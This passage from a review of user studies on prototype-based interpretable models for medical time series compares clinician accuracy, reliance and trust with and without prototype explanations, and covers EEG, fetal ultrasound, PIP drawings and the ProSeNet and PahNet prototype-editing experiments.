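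Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people, and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. After some basic training, they classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. The researchers randomly chose who would have help in which stage, changed the order of the recordings between stages and gave no feedback. The preprint lists each person's accuracy:

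| Participant | Without the model (%) | With the model (%) | Gain (points) | Stage with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 80 | 39 | Second |
| 2 | 40 | 64 | 24 | Second |
| 3 | 47 | 65 | 18 | Second |
| 4 | 48 | 82 | 34 | First |
| 5 | 48 | 75 | 27 | Second |
| 6 | 44 | 59 | 15 | First |
| 7 | 56 | 67 | 11 | First |
| 8 | 52 | 79 | 27 | Second |

With help from ProtoPMed-EEG, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. Practice cannot explain most of this gain, because the three people who had the model's help first still did 20 points better with it, even though they had more practice by the time they worked alone. The five who had its help in the second stage gained 27 points on average. The model clearly improved these people's answers, but eight volunteers are too few to show how much it would help clinicians in general.

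The participants recognised 65% of seizures with the model's help, compared with 45% without it. They also mistook fewer periodic discharges on both sides of the brain for seizures (10% instead of 22%). These are useful improvements, but the participants still missed about a third of the seizures. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because Barnett and colleagues had chosen recordings on which the experts largely agreed.

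Agreement between pairs of participants rose from 47% to 62%. This is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy, because everyone saw the same suggestion for each recording, and people who follow the same suggestion agree even when it is wrong.

Neither version of the paper gives the model's own accuracy on the 100 recordings. If the model was right about 85 of them, people could have scored 85% by copying the tallest bar, and their 71% would mean they often rejected good advice. If it was right about 65, they must have corrected some of its errors. Barnett and colleagues also do not separately report how people did when the model was wrong, so the study does not show whether the prototypes helped anyone notice a mistake.

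### Separating the explanation from the prediction

The bar chart and the prototype always appeared together, so the rise from 47% to 71% shows their combined benefit. The probabilities alone might have produced nearly all of it. Two participants' comments in the preprint fit this possibility. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the model struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* has the same problem, because radiologists received the matched prototypes and the estimated risk of cancer at the same time.

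To separate the two, researchers need a condition in which people see the prediction without the explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, included one. They worked with ultrasound images of fetuses, not time series, but their model also uses prototypes. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of the fetus in 65 images at each of three stages:

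| What the clinicians had | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| The image | 23.5 |
| The image and the model's estimate | 15.7 |
| The image, the estimate and the prototypes | 14.3 |

The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' error by 7.8 days. The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice may also explain part of this gain, since the clinicians saw the prototypes last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to accept every estimate without looking at the image.

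Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The average also hides large differences between clinicians, some of whom did better with the prototypes and some worse. Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit. However, the people who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly those whose errors had fallen.

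These numbers don't apply directly to EEGs. Sonographers normally measure a fetus and are not trained to estimate its age by eye, so they may not have known what to look for in the prototypes. One called the explanations "very confusing". A neurologist who already compares EEGs with remembered cases might find a prototype more useful. But the study shows that clinicians can improve a lot with a prototype model even if the prototypes cause little of the improvement.

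Studies of other kinds of explanation have also had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

### Catching the model's errors

An explanation can improve average accuracy while making errors harder to catch. Suppose a model labels 100 heartbeats as normal or early and is right about 80. Cardiologists accept or reject each label, and prototypes make them more willing to accept:

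| | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prototypes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| With prototypes | 78 | 4 | 82 |

With prototypes, the cardiologists let through 16 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. A study that reported only the last column would omit this increase and make the prototypes look helpful. Such an increase is plausible because a wrong label often comes with a real recording that looks much like the patient's. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, the network's matches looked sensible even though they depended on invisible traces of compression.

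Nicolson and colleagues counted a decision as over-reliance if a clinician followed the model on an image where the clinician's own estimate was better, and as under-reliance if the clinician ignored a better estimate from the model. With prototypes, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not a significant change. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their own answers, but their trust in the model did not increase and, if anything, fell.

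On average, these prototypes did not persuade people to trust the model too much. But individual clinicians reacted very differently, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the prototypes and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%.

Other kinds of explanation have had both good and bad effects on people who received wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions led clinicians to choose worse treatments. The review of 13 studies also describes cases where an explanation of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a good explanation should. The effect probably depends on the type of explanation, the task and the person's expertise.

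*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven studies of medical images. Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, because whether it was justified depends on how often the models were right and whether clinicians could recognize the models' mistakes.

No published study seems to give the same people both prototypes and saliency maps for a time series and compare their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* shows how part of such a study could work. In it, 117 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's advice, then diagnosed them again with written explanations and saliency maps added. For ECGs, researchers could add a phase with prototypes, vary the order of the phases and include enough wrong predictions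 to measure how often people catch them.

*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) explains a forecasting model by showing people a small set of segments from its data, along with the model's predictions. A program scores segments for features such as steep trends and sudden changes, then picks high-scoring ones that differ from one another. In a user study with stock prices, participants who saw these segments understood the model's overall behaviour better than those who saw segments chosen by another method. This suggests that the choice of examples affects how well people understand a model. However, these examples are a post-hoc explanation, not prototypes that the model uses to make forecasts.

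### Pictures for people who cannot read the signal

A real recording is a useful explanation only to someone who can read it. A cardiologist can recognise an early beat in a trace, but most people cannot tell from a smartwatch's motion data whether its owner was walking upstairs or downstairs. *PIP* (Ghods and Cook, 2022) replaces the waveforms with drawings. Before training, the user sketches a picture for each class, such as a figure on a staircase. The network then learns to classify the series and to turn their latent vectors into the right sketches. After training, it draws each prototype the same way. If a prototype lies between two classes, the drawing may blend both sketches.

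Ghods and Cook asked 35 people, including 10 clinicians, to work out a model's prediction from its explanation. The tasks involved human activities, engine faults and spoken Arabic digits. Each person used PIP's drawings, prototypes shown as waveforms, and a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests:

| Explanation | Correct answers (%) | Average time (seconds) |
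|---|---|---|
| PIP's drawings | 90 | 12 |
| Decision tree | 79 | 58 |
| Prototypes as waveforms | 35 | 36 |

On the spoken digits, nobody found the right answer from the waveforms, which is a strong reason for caution about showing waveform prototypes to the public. But the drawings had a large advantage in this comparison. Both prototype displays gave a similarity score above each prototype, so people could easily find the best match, but they still had to work out which class it stood for. That is obvious from a drawing of a staircase, though printing "walking upstairs" under the waveform might have worked just as well.

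The task also did not require anyone to judge whether the model was right. PIP's drawing shows a nurse the model's prediction but contains nothing from the patient's recording that the nurse could check. If the model misclassifies walking as climbing stairs, PIP may still draw a clear staircase. PIP also rescales the distances for each input so that the nearest prototype always gets the best possible score, even if the input resembles none of the prototypes.

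Participants gave the decision tree slightly higher trust ratings than the drawings, although 24 of the 35 chose PIP as the most interpretable model. Ten of the 11 who preferred the tree worked in science or engineering, and some participants said they liked being able to see how the tree was built. The researchers made the drawings themselves, so the study does not test whether people benefit from designing their own.

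PIP was also less accurate than the best black-box models. Its average error on the three datasets was 10.1%, compared with 4.2% for a residual network and 6.3% for ROCKET.

### Editing the prototypes

People can also use prototypes to change a model. A cardiologist who sees that a prototype for early beats is full of electrical noise could replace it with a cleaner recording, delete it, or add another one. Ming and colleagues designed ProSeNet to allow all three kinds of edit. After the edits, they train the network again with two changes:

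1. At every training step, they set each prototype to the current encoding of its chosen sequence, instead of adjusting the prototype's vector freely.
2. They skip projection, because every prototype already corresponds to a sequence.

The encoder and the last layer's weights therefore adapt to the user's choices. The cardiologist controls which recordings serve as prototypes, but not what the encoder uses to compare them, so removing a noisy prototype may not stop the network from responding to noise.

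Ming and colleagues tested editing on short restaurant reviews, not time series. They recruited people online and asked 70 questions. Each question showed a review and three prototypes, and people chose the prototype that expressed the most similar sentiment, or "none of the above". One of the three was ProSeNet's closest match, and the other two were random. After quality checks, each question had about 12 valid answers, and the researchers counted the most popular one as correct.

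ProSeNet's match was the most popular answer 61.8% of the time. Individual people chose the most popular answer 66.7% of the time, so the questions were not easy. The researchers then looked at each prototype that had lost the vote, along with similar reviews. They deleted the prototype if those reviews expressed inconsistent sentiments, and replaced it with a better one if the reviews were consistent but it was a poor example of them. Of the 80 prototypes, they changed 13 and removed five.

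After retraining, agreement with the crowd rose to 68.2%, while accuracy on the test set was essentially unchanged. This is encouraging, but the evidence is modest because, with about 70 questions, a rise of 6.4 percentage points amounts to four or five more agreements. Ming and colleagues don't say whether the second round used new reviews. If it reused the old ones, the edits had targeted exactly the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers also left out questions where most people chose "none of the above", although these may have been the worst matches. The rate for that option was 13.1% in both rounds.

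The crowd judged only whether the sentiments matched. Nobody used the prototypes to make a decision or find an error, and the researchers made the edits themselves. *ProtoSteer* (2019) gives experts an interactive program for inspecting and revising ProSeNet's prototypes. Case studies and interviews covering reviews and vehicle fault logs suggested that experts could obtain shorter, more interpretable prototypes while keeping accuracy similar. These findings support the idea that experts can edit prototypes without a programmer, but they don't show that the edited models help mechanics repair cars.

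Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*, tried editing on ECGs. Their network, PahNet, resembles ProSeNet but uses a weighted combination of all the time steps instead of only the last hidden state. It classifies single heartbeats as coming from a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that starts in the upper chambers) or another rhythm. To add prototypes, the researchers did the following:

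1. They trained ten volunteers from their laboratory to read ECGs and divided them into pairs.
2. They excluded every heartbeat within a distance of 2 from an existing prototype, so that the volunteers saw only beats that the prototypes covered poorly.
3. Each pair picked beats that were typical of the data but different from the existing prototypes.
4. Experts chose the best of these as new prototypes, and the researchers adjusted the model to include them.

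They did this for three prototype models:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PahNet | 81.0 | 84.1 |
| ProSeNet | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| ProtoryNet | 77.1 | 81.3 |

PahNet's gain amounts to more than 700 extra correct labels in a test set of about 24,500 beats. PahNet also overtook an LSTM with attention but no prototypes, which reached 82.3%. However, Xie and colleagues did not compare the experts' choices with the same number of beats picked at random from those that passed the distance filter, so the filter, the extra prototypes and the additional training may have produced much of the gain without any expertise. Peng and colleagues made no similar comparison when they edited the Spring Festival prototype in ProtoTS. Xie and colleagues also split the heartbeats at random, not by patient, and did not test whether the new prototypes helped anyone understand the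 model.

Editing prototypes also cannot add information that the model never receives. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation partly by the irregular intervals between beats, but PahNet processes one beat at a time, so a cardiologist could not choose a prototype that shows the irregular rhythm. Xie and colleagues list the single-beat input among PahNet's limitations and plan to use sequences of beats instead.
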